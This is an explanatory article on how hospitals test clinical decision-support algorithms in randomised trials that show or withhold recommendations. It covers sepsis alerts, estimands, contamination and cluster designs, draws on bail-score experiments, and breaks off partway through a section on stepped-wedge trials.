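# Testing clinical decision-support algorithms in live care: trials that show or withhold the recommendation

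## What is a trial of shown and withheld recommendations, and why is accuracy not enough?

A decision-support algorithm is software that uses a patient's data to give the clinician a risk estimate, a warning or a recommendation, and leaves the decision to the clinician. Many now run inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a hospital or clinic stores patient data and clinicians write notes and place orders. One of the most widespread comes from Epic Systems, a large American EHR supplier. It warns of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the current version in August 2025.

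The advice takes many forms. A ward nurse may get a warning that a patient is likely to deteriorate in the next few hours. A paediatrician may get a recommendation to start a blood thinner in a child at high risk of a clot. A clinic doctor may get a comment that their consultation note records high blood pressure but no plan to measure it again. Such a comment may come from a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can read clinical notes and write advice in ordinary language.

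In each case the hospital or clinic wants to know whether patients do better when clinicians see the algorithm's advice. A trial of shown and withheld recommendations tests this by running the algorithm on every patient but showing clinicians the advice for only some of them, chosen by chance (randomisation). The other patients form the control group. The system stores their advice as a withheld recommendation, which no clinician sees.

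The random draw can be very simple. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial at a children's hospital in Nashville. Whenever a clinician ordered an admission, a hidden rule in the EHR generated a random binary value that determined the child's group. A blood specialist reviewed the high-risk cases and gave the advice by telephone or in person. A draw can also assign a whole group of patients at once, called a cluster, such as all the patients of one clinician, ward or hospital. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes a sepsis trial called SCREEN, which covers 45 wards in five hospitals. The treating team sees the alert on some wards, while on the others the same alert runs in the back end of the EHR, hidden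 from the team.

Randomisation makes the two groups alike on average in everything except whether the recommendation is shown, including things nobody thought to measure. Both groups also experience the same winter, staff shortages and change of antibiotic policy. If fewer patients die in one group, the cause is either the advice or chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance alone could plausibly produce.

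### From the record to the patient

An algorithm that has already proved accurate still needs such a trial. The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) explains it as the probability that the model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who does not. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The AUROC therefore measures how well the software sorts patients, but their recovery also depends on what happens after the sorting.

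In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old woman had bowel surgery two days ago. At 2 a.m., a nurse records a faster pulse and a slight fever, and the laboratory reports a high white-cell count. The algorithm uses these data to predict her risk of sepsis, which now exceeds the hospital's threshold. Crossing that threshold is the trigger for a warning on the nurse's screen. The nurse calls the doctor, who examines the patient and decides that she probably has an infection. She gets antibiotics at 3 a.m., when she might otherwise have waited until the morning round, and she may or may not recover.

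Researchers can measure both what clinicians did along this chain, such as the time to antibiotics (a process measure), and what happened to the patient, such as her survival (a patient outcome). An accurate algorithm may improve neither, because any step in the chain can fail.

Decision support can fail at the very start because the data it needs are not yet available. Epic advises against relying on its newer sepsis model during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases because the patients met the definition of sepsis before the model could give a usable score.

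Advice can also come too late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined the older Epic model over 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The median warning time was zero minutes, which means at least half of the warnings came no earlier than the sepsis itself.

An accurate algorithm can also fail to help because it predicts what the clinician already suspects. A doctor who orders a blood culture suspects an infection, so software that reads the order can predict sepsis very well without telling the doctor anything new. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that this explains part of the older Epic model's apparent success. The model picked out high-risk patients in 87% of cases when it was assessed on all the data, 63% when the data stopped at the point where clinicians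 suspected sepsis, and 53% when they stopped before the blood culture. The newer model does better here. Wong and colleagues found that its correct predictions of sepsis came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first relevant order, depending on the health system.

Sometimes a warning is early and new, but clinicians can do little about it. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, is easy to detect from routine blood tests, but no drug reliably reverses it. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) randomised 2,208 patients with the condition and found that the alert changed their care without improving their kidney function. Staff may also lack the means to act. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) cites a Duke University model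 that predicted which patients would soon be readmitted to hospital. Staff could intervene for only about a quarter of the discharges it flagged.

Finally, clinicians may ignore the advice. Amusa and colleagues describe an early-warning alert, also at Duke, that fired more than 175,000 times in a year, and over 100 times a day for some patients. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts. This is understandable, given how often such alerts can be wrong. Even with the newer Epic model, set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis at the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. When a condition is rare, a model can have a respectable AUROC and still produce many false alarms.

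Walker and colleagues reported, more clearly than most, how many high-risk patients were lost at each step between prediction and treatment. Their model performed well in the control group, where its AUROC was 0.80 and it had rated 86% of the children who developed clots as high-risk. In the group assigned to get the advice, it rated 974 hospital stays as high-risk. The research team worked only on weekdays and reviewed 490 of these. They judged 203 of the patients unsuitable for a blood thinner, for reasons such as birth before 34 weeks of pregnancy or upcoming major surgery, and recommended treatment for the other 287. The ward teams started it in 74. So the recommendations led to treatment in about one in thirteen high-risk stays, and clots were no rarer than in the control group. Some of the refusals look sensible, because the child was about to go home or the catheter that raised the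 risk was about to be removed.

Better prediction alone may help few additional patients, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 50 patients on a set of wards are heading for a serious complication. The algorithm flags 60% of them in time, the clinician was unaware of the danger in half of those cases, the clinician acts on half of these new warnings, and the treatment saves one in five patients who receive it. The number saved is 50 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1.5 patients. A perfect algorithm that flagged all 50 would raise the number to 2.5. Keeping the original algorithm but persuading clinicians to act on every new warning would raise it to 3. A test of accuracy can measure the first of these four rates, but not the other three.

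### The usual stages of evaluation

Developers usually begin with past records and work towards live care in about five stages, though lists differ slightly. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) describes six because it separates tests on the developers' own data from tests on data from other places and later years.

A test on past records is inexpensive, can cover hundreds of thousands of patients, and shows whether the data contain a usable signal. But as Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, it cannot show that a physician who sees the signal will do anything differently, let alone that the patient will fare better. Its accuracy results also need careful interpretation. Patel and colleagues pooled outside tests of the older Epic sepsis model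 and got an AUROC of 0.65, where the company had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The result also depends on how predictions are counted. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) scored the newer model on about 32,000 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis set in, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately, which is closer to what a nurse deals with on shift.

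In a silent run, the algorithm works on live data and the system records its outputs, but no clinician sees them. This catches faults that tests on archived data miss. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that reads kidney ultrasound images of infants and found that its AUROC fell from 0.90 on past data to 0.50 on new patients, largely because the new images came in a different file format. They fixed the model before it could affect care. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of how hospitals deploy such tools, reports that there is no formal guidance for silent runs yet. A silent run can show how often the algorithm would trigger and how often it would be right, but not how clinicians would react. It can also be too late for a silent run. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both Epic models silently side by side, but the hospitals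 already depended on them for care.

The next step is a small live pilot, in which a few clinicians see the advice and use it. Researchers learn whether the clinicians understand the display, when they override the advice, whether they rely on it too much, and how the tool affects their working day. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for this stage, focuses on safety and human factors (*Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, 2026). A pilot on two wards may expose a dangerous design, but it will almost never include enough deaths to show whether the tool prevents any.

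The randomised trial is the stage that can measure how displaying the advice affects patients. It is slow and expensive, and its result is an average for one version of the software in the hospitals that took part. If a trial finds no benefit, researchers can't tell which step failed unless they recorded each one, as the Nashville team did.

Monitoring after adoption can detect when a model has become less accurate because the patients, the laboratory equipment or the coding habits have changed. But a useful warning distorts the data used to judge it. If the nurse sees the alert, the doctor treats early and the sepsis never develops, the record shows a high score followed by no sepsis, just as it would after a false alarm. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* adds that data from patients whose care an algorithm has influenced may be unfit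 for training new models.

Most tools never reach the later stages of testing. According to *Viewpoint* in Becker's Hospital Review, Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg, who both develop machine learning for medicine, complained in *Nature Medicine* in April 2026 that much of the literature still concerns performance on past or highly controlled data. They suspect that research funding favours novelty and good accuracy figures over patient outcomes.

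### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

A hospital can look for evidence on outcomes without a trial by switching the algorithm on for everyone and comparing the months after with the months before. *How to study improvement interventions* calls this an uncontrolled before-and-after study and notes that it mixes the effect of the tool with the effects of whatever else was changing at the time.

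The best-known recent example is COMPOSER, a sepsis algorithm at the University of California, San Diego. Amusa and colleagues report that, among 6,217 patients with sepsis, the share who died in hospital was 1.9 percentage points lower in the 145 days after the launch than expected from the 705 days before it, which amounts to 22 more survivors. That would be an excellent result, and it may be real. But the study ran from January 2021 to April 2023, so the "before" period includes nearly two years of the covid-19 pandemic, while the "after" period covers a single winter and early spring. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how many patients would have died without the tool. Such a model can adjust only for changes that were measured, so the estimate is reliable only if the other changes did not matter.

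Several kinds of change can distort a before-and-after comparison, including a change in case mix, the blend of mild and severe illness among the patients. Case mix varies with the seasons and epidemics, and the tool itself can change it. Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 100 patients and 20 die. An alert then prompts doctors to look harder, and they find 25 patients with milder sepsis whom they would otherwise have missed, one of whom dies. Mortality among diagnosed patients has dropped from 20% to under 17%, although nobody is better off. Some evidence suggests that alerts do increase diagnoses. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled the studies of kidney alerts. They found that clinicians recorded the diagnosis about 28% more often with alerts, but they rated the certainty of that figure as very low.

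Staffing also matters. A ward that fills its vacant nursing posts in the spring will give antibiotics sooner in the summer, with or without new software. Hospitals usually buy a sepsis algorithm because they have become worried about sepsis, and for the same reason they hold training sessions, introduce new order forms and have a senior doctor question every delay.

Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, call this a rising tide because every hospital improves, whether or not it has the new tool. Their clearest examples come from studies with a comparison group. After one Boston hospital introduced standard treatment plans for several common operations, its patients went home sooner. So did patients at neighbouring hospitals without the plans, and the average hospital stay across the United States fell from 9.1 days in 1990 to 7.8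 in 1995. The MERIT trial randomised whole hospitals either to introduce emergency teams for deteriorating patients or to carry on as before. Cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care became rarer in both groups, so looking only at the hospitals with the teams would have suggested that the teams worked. The fall was larger in the control hospitals, at 1.41 per 1,000 admissions against 0.39, though chance could explain the difference.

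Adding a comparison hospital helps if it is truly comparable, but size and teaching status are poor guides to whether it is. This problem affects how to interpret the literature on these tools. Taj and colleagues found nine studies that showed AI advice to clinicians in general adult medicine and compared the results with care without it. Four reported fewer deaths, but three of those four were not randomised.

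Care may also improve during a randomised trial for other reasons, but this affects both groups, so the difference between them can still be attributed to the advice. Chen, Hemming and colleagues warn that where care is improving fast everywhere, a new tool has less left to improve. A tool with disappointing trial results might therefore do more in a health system where nothing else is changing.

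## What exactly should be compared?

Two teams could test the same sepsis algorithm in the same hospital and report effects that differ tenfold because one averaged over all admitted patients and the other only over those who triggered a warning. A trial protocol therefore has to state its estimand, the exact quantity being estimated, by specifying the patients, the two conditions being compared, the outcome and the time period.

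Four letters are enough to write it down, in the notation of Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*:

- Z is 1 if the system shows the advice and 0 if it hides it.
- R is the recommendation, which the system records either way.
- D is the clinician's decision, such as whether to start antibiotics.
- Y is the outcome, such as whether the patient dies within 30 days.

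The quantity of interest is the average Y if clinicians saw the advice for every patient, minus the average Y if they saw it for none. No hospital can do both at once, but after a random draw each group can stand in for one of the two:

effect = (mean of Y where Z = 1) − (mean of Y where Z = 0)

If 8.0% of patients die in the shown group and 8.5% in the hidden group, the effect is −0.5 percentage points, or five fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Neither R nor D appears in the formula. A patient whose nurse closed the warning unread still counts in the shown group, which makes this an intention-to-treat analysis. Dropping such patients would spoil the comparison because nobody can identify their counterparts in the hidden group. R and D are still worth recording because R identifies the patients to study and D helps explain the result.

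### All patients, or only those who trigger?

Suppose each group has 10,000 admissions, the algorithm triggers in 1,000 of them, and showing the advice averts five deaths. Mortality falls by 0.05 percentage points across all admissions and by 0.5 points among triggered patients. If the advice makes no difference to anyone else, the effect across all patients equals the effect among triggered patients multiplied by the share who trigger. A hospital board deciding whether to buy the software may want the figure for all admissions, while a doctor looking at a warning wants the one for triggered patients. A difference of five deaths is easier to detect among 1,000 patients than among 10,000, so a trial of triggered patients can be smaller.

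Researchers running such a trial need to know which patients triggered an alert in both groups. In the control group, they can learn this only from the withheld recommendations. Without those, they would have to find comparison patients some other way, perhaps by taking everyone diagnosed with sepsis. But alerts can change who gets a diagnosis, so the two groups would no longer be alike. If the recommendations are stored, researchers can compare patients whom the same software flagged at the same threshold before anyone saw a recommendation, so the groups differ only by chance.

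Comparing only the patients who triggered a warning can miss effects on other patients, because the absence of a warning can also influence care. A doctor who knows that the software is in use may feel reassured when no warning appears, and wait longer with a patient whom the algorithm has missed. Researchers can check for this by also reporting deaths among all patients. That may not be enough if the trial hides half of the warnings at random, patient by patient, because clinicians who know that a warning may have been hidden have less reason to be reassured than they would in routine use.

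### Why only the first trigger counts

The algorithm may trigger a dozen times for a patient who stays ten days, but only the first trigger gives a fair comparison, because before it nobody has seen any advice about that patient. Every later trigger depends partly on the care given since the first, which the first advice may have changed.

A small example shows how badly this can mislead. In each group, 100 patients trigger on Monday, 50 with a mild infection and 50 with a severe one. Ten of the severe patients will die regardless of treatment, and one of the mild patients will die unless treated early. In the shown group, doctors treat early, all the mild patients recover, and only the 50 severe patients trigger again on Tuesday. In the control group, all 100 trigger again. Among patients who trigger on Tuesday, 10 of 50 die in the shown group (20%) and 11 of 100 die in the control group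 (11%), so the advice appears harmful even though it saved a life. Counting everyone who triggered on Monday gives the correct comparison, 10 deaths in the shown group and 11 in the control group.

Each patient enters the analysis at the first trigger and stays in the assigned group, and the researchers count outcomes from that moment to a fixed day. The estimand is the effect of showing the first warning and any that follow. If the system randomizes again at every trigger, the trial estimates a different effect, because a doctor may see a patient's second warning after the first was hidden.

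### Advice can help only where it changes a decision

Suppose an algorithm recommends starting antibiotics at each of 1,000 first triggers. In 700 of these cases, clinicians would start antibiotics without seeing the recommendation. In 100 of the other 300, they would start antibiotics only if shown it. If the antibiotics prevent death in 5% of those 100 patients, showing the recommendation averts five deaths per 1,000 first triggers.

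In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, the 700 decisions are "always aligned" with the recommendation, the 100 are "yielding", and the remaining 200 are "never aligned". They add a "contrarian" type, in which the clinician would have done what was recommended without the advice but does the opposite after seeing it.

No one can identify which patients had a yielding clinician, but a trial can estimate how many did. Clinicians give antibiotics in 800 of 1,000 cases when they see the advice and in 700 of 1,000 when they do not. If no decision is contrarian, meaning that no clinician gives antibiotics only when the advice is withheld, the difference of 100 cases, or 10%, is the share of patients whose clinician yielded. Dividing the overall effect of 0.5 percentage points by 10% gives a benefit of 5 percentage points among those patients.

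The same algorithm can therefore look better or worse depending on where researchers test it. With the same accuracy, it would avert fewer than two deaths in a hospital whose clinicians would already act in 900 of the 1,000 cases and would follow the advice in a third of the other 100. The definition of D also needs a deadline. A doctor who would have prescribed antibiotics on the morning round counts as already acting if D means "treated today", but not if it means "treated within three hours".

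### Compared with what?

So far the control group has received usual care, but there are other options, and each answers its own question.

| What clinicians in the control group get | What the trial then tests |
|---|---|
| Usual care, with the advice hidden | Whether adding the tool to present care helps patients |
| The risk score without a recommendation | Whether recommending an action adds anything to stating the risk |
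| An alert from a simple rule, such as a fast pulse plus a fever | Whether the algorithm is better than something much cheaper |
| A generic reminder to consider sepsis | Whether advice about this patient does more than a prompt to think |

Usual care is the right control for a hospital that is choosing between the tool and nothing new. But usual care differs between hospitals, and at some it already includes a sepsis alert. A benefit over usual care also doesn't show why the tool worked, because any box on the screen might have made the doctor look again.

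The other controls need more careful design. A simple rule will flag some patients the algorithm does not, and vice versa, so comparing only the patients who triggered the alert assigned to their group would compare different kinds of patients. The trial has to run both alerts in the background for everyone and compare all patients who set off either one. If a generic reminder appears at the moment the algorithm triggers, it already conveys the algorithm's most useful information, that this patient needs attention now, so the trial tests only the wording and detail of the advice. To test the algorithm's choice of patients as well, the trial has to show the reminder on a schedule that doesn't depend on the algorithm.

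Hospitals often introduce software along with staff training and a team that responds to the alerts. If a trial gives one group all three and the other group none, it tests the whole package. That may be what a hospital wants to know before buying the package, but the result doesn't show how much the algorithm contributed. Mortality might be 10% with none of the three, 9% with the training and the team, and 8.5% with all three. The package would then save 15 lives per 1,000 patients, five of them because of the algorithm. To isolate the algorithm, researchers can give both groups the training and the team and randomise only the advice, provided that control-group staff can still call the team. The Nashville trial of clot prevention in children also tested a package, the model plus a blood specialist.

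The same problem arises outside medicine. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) studied a court risk score in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, together with the policy changes that came with it, so its results reflect the whole reform rather than the score alone.

### The human, the algorithm or both?

A trial that shows or withholds the recommendation compares clinicians who have the algorithm with clinicians working alone. It leaves out the algorithm working alone, which is worth testing even where a human must decide, because people can make poor use of good advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that on average people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

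Methods for comparing all three come from a courtroom experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there either releases the person on a signed promise to return or demands cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the Public Safety Assessment, the score used in Mecklenburg County, improves this decision. The assessment uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation.

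Court staff calculated the scores for every case, but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not influence them. The researchers analysed only each person's first hearing, which gave 1,891 cases from the first year. The printout also contained the person's criminal history. Judges in the control group lacked the history, the scores and the recommendation, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the three.

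The judge demanded bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the printout, but Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the printout did affect decisions in those cases. By the counts in their longer 2024 preprint, the decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. The advice made the judge stricter with some people and more lenient with others, and these changes cancelled out in the overall bail rate.

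**Did the decisions get better?** Imai and colleagues sort people by what would happen to them under each decision. Applied to medicine, "safe" patients recover with or without treatment, "preventable" cases recover only with it, and "risky" patients die either way. Good advice leads clinicians to treat more of the preventable cases and fewer of the safe ones. Researchers see each patient's outcome under only one decision, so they can't observe the patient's type, but a trial can still show whether clinicians treated more or fewer preventable and safe cases. If fewer patients die in the shown group, clinicians must have treated more of the preventable cases, because treatment doesn't change whether the others die. If fewer patients end up both untreated and well, clinicians must have treated more of the safe ones, which is needless treatment that a comparison of deaths alone would miss.

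Estimating the size of these changes requires the stronger assumption that the researchers' data include everything relevant the judge knew. Under that assumption, Imai and colleagues estimated that 67% of people would attend court and 20% would fail to attend, whatever the judge decided. The bail decision could change attendance for only the remaining 13%. The printout had little overall effect on decisions about any of these groups. There was weak evidence that it made the judge more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with high-risk men.

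Ben-Michael and colleagues use a simpler standard, judging each decision against what would have happened without any action. In medical terms, a clinician errs by not treating a patient who then deteriorates (a miss) or by treating one who would have recovered anyway (a needless treatment). But once a clinician has treated a patient, nobody can know whether the treatment was needed.

Randomisation avoids this problem. The share of patients who would recover untreated is the same in both groups, apart from chance, and clinicians either leave each of these patients untreated or treat them needlessly. If the number who are left untreated and recover is 30 per 1,000 lower in the shown group, the number treated needlessly must be 30 per 1,000 higher. The trial therefore shows the difference in needless treatments between the groups, although the total in each group remains unknown.

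Whether the advice is worth having depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose it adds 30 needless courses of antibiotics but prevents 15 missed cases of sepsis. If the two errors were equally bad, clinicians would do better without the advice. If a needless course is a tenth as bad as a missed case, the 30 needless courses are only as bad as three missed cases, and the advice does more good than harm. A trial can't determine that weight, so someone has to choose it, preferably before seeing the results.

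The method gives a range for how well the algorithm would perform alone. The clinician and the algorithm score the same on patients where they agree. When the algorithm would have treated a patient whom the clinician did not, the record shows what happened without treatment. The uncertainty comes from patients whom the clinician treated but the algorithm would not have. Their outcomes without treatment are unknown, so researchers calculate the best and worst cases. The method works for any algorithm that can run on the stored data, including one built after the trial.

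In Dane County, the printout made no significant difference to the judge's error rate in anticipating new crimes. Following the score alone would have meant requiring bail from more people who did not need it. The judge alone did better than the score alone if needless bail was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then committed a crime. At the lower weights tested, the data did not show which was better. The researchers also tested Llama 3, an LLM from 2024, which was harsher than the judge too. The comparison was uneven because the model received only the inputs to the score, while the judge had a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family. The result is also weak evidence about today's much stronger models.

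Those analyses covered about 40% of the cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% avoided cash bail when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. Yet new criminal activity occurred in 28% of all cases with the printout and 27% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers suspect that the score separated high from low risk poorly and that bail deterred few people. They estimate that bail could change the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If the advice changed 5.6% of decisions, as in the earlier data, and 5% of those changes could affect what the person did, it would improve at most about three outcomes per 1,000 cases.

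### From the courtroom to the ward

Hospitals can copy the random assignment and the stored recommendations directly. The methods that use D are harder to transfer because they assume that the advice affects the outcome only through the recorded decision. This is plausible for bail, since an arrested person has little reason to care whether the judge saw a score, although Griffin and colleagues note that the lawyers on both sides also had access to the score. On a ward, a sepsis warning may also lead a nurse to check the patient more often or a doctor to order fluids. If D records only antibiotics, dividing the effect by the yielding share gives an estimate for antibiotics that includes any benefit from this other care. Researchers can define D more broadly, or report only the overall difference in Y, which does not depend on this assumption.

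Imai and colleagues also assume that the stricter decision never makes the outcome worse. A defendant in jail can hardly skip a court date, but treatments have side effects. A blood thinner that prevents a clot can cause a fatal bleed, so the assumption may be reasonable when Y is a new clot and wrong when Y is death. Ben-Michael and colleagues do not need this assumption, but they acknowledge that their measure leaves out what happens with treatment, so a patient who would die with or without antibiotics counts as correctly treated.

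The assumption that the data contain everything the decision-maker knew is especially doubtful in medicine, because a doctor can see that a patient is grey and confused before anyone records it. Imai and colleagues doubted the assumption even for the judge, and checked how their estimates changed when they relaxed it.

Finally, both methods assume that advice about one case does not affect decisions about the next. Imai and colleagues found no sign of this, but their test could reliably detect only a large effect, roughly a 2.7-fold change in the odds of a harsher decision. A doctor who has seen a hundred sepsis warnings may learn to look for the same signs in patients whose warnings are hidden. The control group would then benefit from the algorithm too, and the trial would underestimate its effect.

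## Should patients, clinicians, wards or hospitals be randomised?

Contamination occurs when the advice influences the control group. Trials usually guard against it by randomising clusters, so that a clinician, ward or hospital sees the advice for every patient or for none. But patients on the same ward share nurses, doctors and ward routines, so 100 patients from one ward provide less information than 100 from across the hospital. A cluster trial therefore needs more patients than one that randomises individual patients, by a factor called the design effect.

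Contamination also raises the number of patients needed. Suppose an alert prevents ten deaths per 1,000 patients, and doctors who have learned from it prevent three per 1,000 in the control group. The trial then measures an effect of seven. The number of patients needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting seven takes about twice as many patients as detecting ten. Randomising wards would therefore need fewer patients only if the design effect was below about two. But a larger trial that randomised patients would still estimate the effect at seven rather than ten.

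Few trials have randomised clusters so far. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice, three-quarters of them laboratory experiments or tests on written cases. Among these trials, 189 randomised individual decision-makers, 52 randomised single decisions and 11 randomised groups of decision-makers. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, found four cluster trials among 54 randomised trials of AI in real care.

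### Patients and single alerts

Randomising patients gives the most precise result for a given number of patients, and it is cheap. The EHR can store each patient's assignment or derive it from whether the record number is odd or even, although staff can work out that rule. The Nashville trial of clot prevention randomised patients, as did trials of alerts for acute kidney injury. Researchers can also randomise each alert separately, but no hospital would use the tool that way.

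Contamination depends on how much clinicians can learn from the algorithm and apply to control patients. No doctor can calculate a risk score from 50 laboratory values in their head, so hiding the score is enough to withhold it, but a reminder to repeat a high blood pressure reading is easy to remember and apply to a control patient. *PLUS-IS-LESS project*, the protocol of a Swiss trial, describes an algorithm that uses a clinical score, a blood test and lung ultrasound to decide who needs antibiotics for a chest infection. The researchers thought it highly likely that doctors treating both groups would use the same tools on control patients, so they randomised clusters.

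Patients can also affect one another through scarce resources. If a warning gets one patient the last intensive care bed, a control patient may have to wait. The trial would then exaggerate the benefit of showing the advice to everybody, because part of the difference between the groups would come from harm to the control group.

### Clinicians

Randomising clinicians prevents those in the control group from learning directly from the advice, though they may hear about it from colleagues or take over a patient whose last doctor saw it. This design therefore works best in clinics where one person handles the whole visit. On a ward, a patient may have three nurses in a day, so the protocol has to specify whose assignment counts. The software also needs to identify the user, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest storing a table that links each clinician's ID to an assignment.

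A few sites can supply many clinicians. *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication*, the protocol of a cluster-randomised trial in cancer care, lists 166 clinicians at ten sites. The trial tested whether prompting clinicians, patients or both would encourage conversations about what patients want from their care. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* reports that, among 4,450 patients, prompting both brought a marginal improvement over an active control.

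### Wards and beds

Randomisation by ward suits an alert that goes to a whole team. The SCREEN sepsis trial covers 45 wards. CONCERN, a trial of an early-warning system, covered 74 hospital units, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Contamination comes from nurses who work on several wards, emergency teams that serve the whole hospital and patients who change wards.

The number of wards matters as much as the number of patients. Medical Economics (2024) describes a study at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York that compared wards where staff received deterioration alerts with wards where the system generated alerts but did not send them. The study included 2,740 patients but only four wards, which were not randomised. If the wards with alerts also had better nurses, adding more patients would not show whether the alerts or the nurses caused a difference in outcomes.

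Randomising beds gives more units to randomise, but the same staff care for both groups. The CoMET trial (NCT04359641) randomised beds on an 85-bed floor for cardiology and heart surgery patients at the University of Virginia. CoMET (Continuous Monitoring of Event Trajectories) combines signals from heart monitors with laboratory results and nurses' measurements. Every 15 minutes it updates a display of how far the patient's risk of deterioration has risen.

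*Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. The researchers divided the floor's 56 rooms into 14 clusters, averaging six beds each, and every two months they randomly chose again which clusters had the display. In those rooms, the scores also went into the EHR, and research coordinators discussed them on ward rounds. If a score rose by two or more within three hours, the guideline suggested that the nurse assess the patient and consider alerting a doctor, but it did not require any response. In the other rooms, nobody was to display, chart or mention the score. The main outcome was the number of hours without a serious deterioration in the first 21 days, with a maximum of 504. Patients who died scored zero, and a patient who needed an emergency transfer to intensive care in hour 26 scored 25.

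*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass and colleagues, February 2026) found no difference in the main outcome across 10,422 hospital visits. Among patients who deteriorated, those with the display had more event-free hours beforehand, but this could be due to chance.

The null result is hard to interpret because clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of beds with displays, and sicker patients tended to be moved into them. Anyone in the corridor could see which beds had a display. The analysis covered patients only until they moved. The researchers had planned for an 11% loss from moves and from rooms changing groups, but a larger sample makes up only for losses unrelated to the patient's condition.

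Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, of whom 50 would deteriorate without the display, and the display prevents five of these events. The shown group has 45 events, or 4.5%. In the control group, nurses worry about ten of the 50 and move them to display beds before they deteriorate. That leaves 40 events among 990 patients, or 4.0%, so the display looks harmful even though it helped. Nobody knows whether a bias of this size occurred in Virginia. The display may not have helped, which would be unsurprising for a tool that required no response. Counting all patients in the group of their first bed would have avoided this bias, though the moves would still have diluted any benefit.

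### Hospitals and time periods

Randomising hospitals gives the best protection against contamination because they share few staff and patients, but recruiting enough of them is difficult. With five hospitals in each group, one unusual hospital can determine the result. INSPIRE, a trial of prompts about antibiotic choice in pneumonia, recruited 59 American hospitals. Clinicians at 29 of them saw an estimate of the patient's risk of a resistant infection when they ordered antibiotics. ACP JournalWise reports that these hospitals used fewer broad-spectrum antibiotics, with no difference in length of stay or admission to intensive care. The prompts came with monthly coaching and feedback, so the trial tested all three together.

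A department can also switch the tool on and off for everyone on randomly chosen days or weeks. Both groups then have the same staff and similar kinds of patients. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* explains that designs which compare each cluster with itself are more efficient than ordinary cluster trials. Contamination can occur between periods, because doctors remember the software's earlier advice and a patient may stay through both kinds of day. This method therefore suits brief visits, such as those to an emergency department. It is rare. Wang and Baiocchi found only six trials that randomised decisions in blocks, such as days. CoMET randomised beds for two months at a time.

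### Introducing the tool in steps

Hospital managers may refuse to withhold a tool they believe in, or may have only enough trainers for a few wards at a time. In a stepped-wedge trial, every cluster starts without the tool and the clusters switch to it one after another, ideally in random order. With four clusters and five periods, it looks like this:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
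|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | hidden | shown | shown | shown | shown |
| Cluster B | hidden | hidden | shown | shown | shown |
| Cluster C | hidden | hidden | hidden | shown | shown |
| Cluster D | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden | shown |

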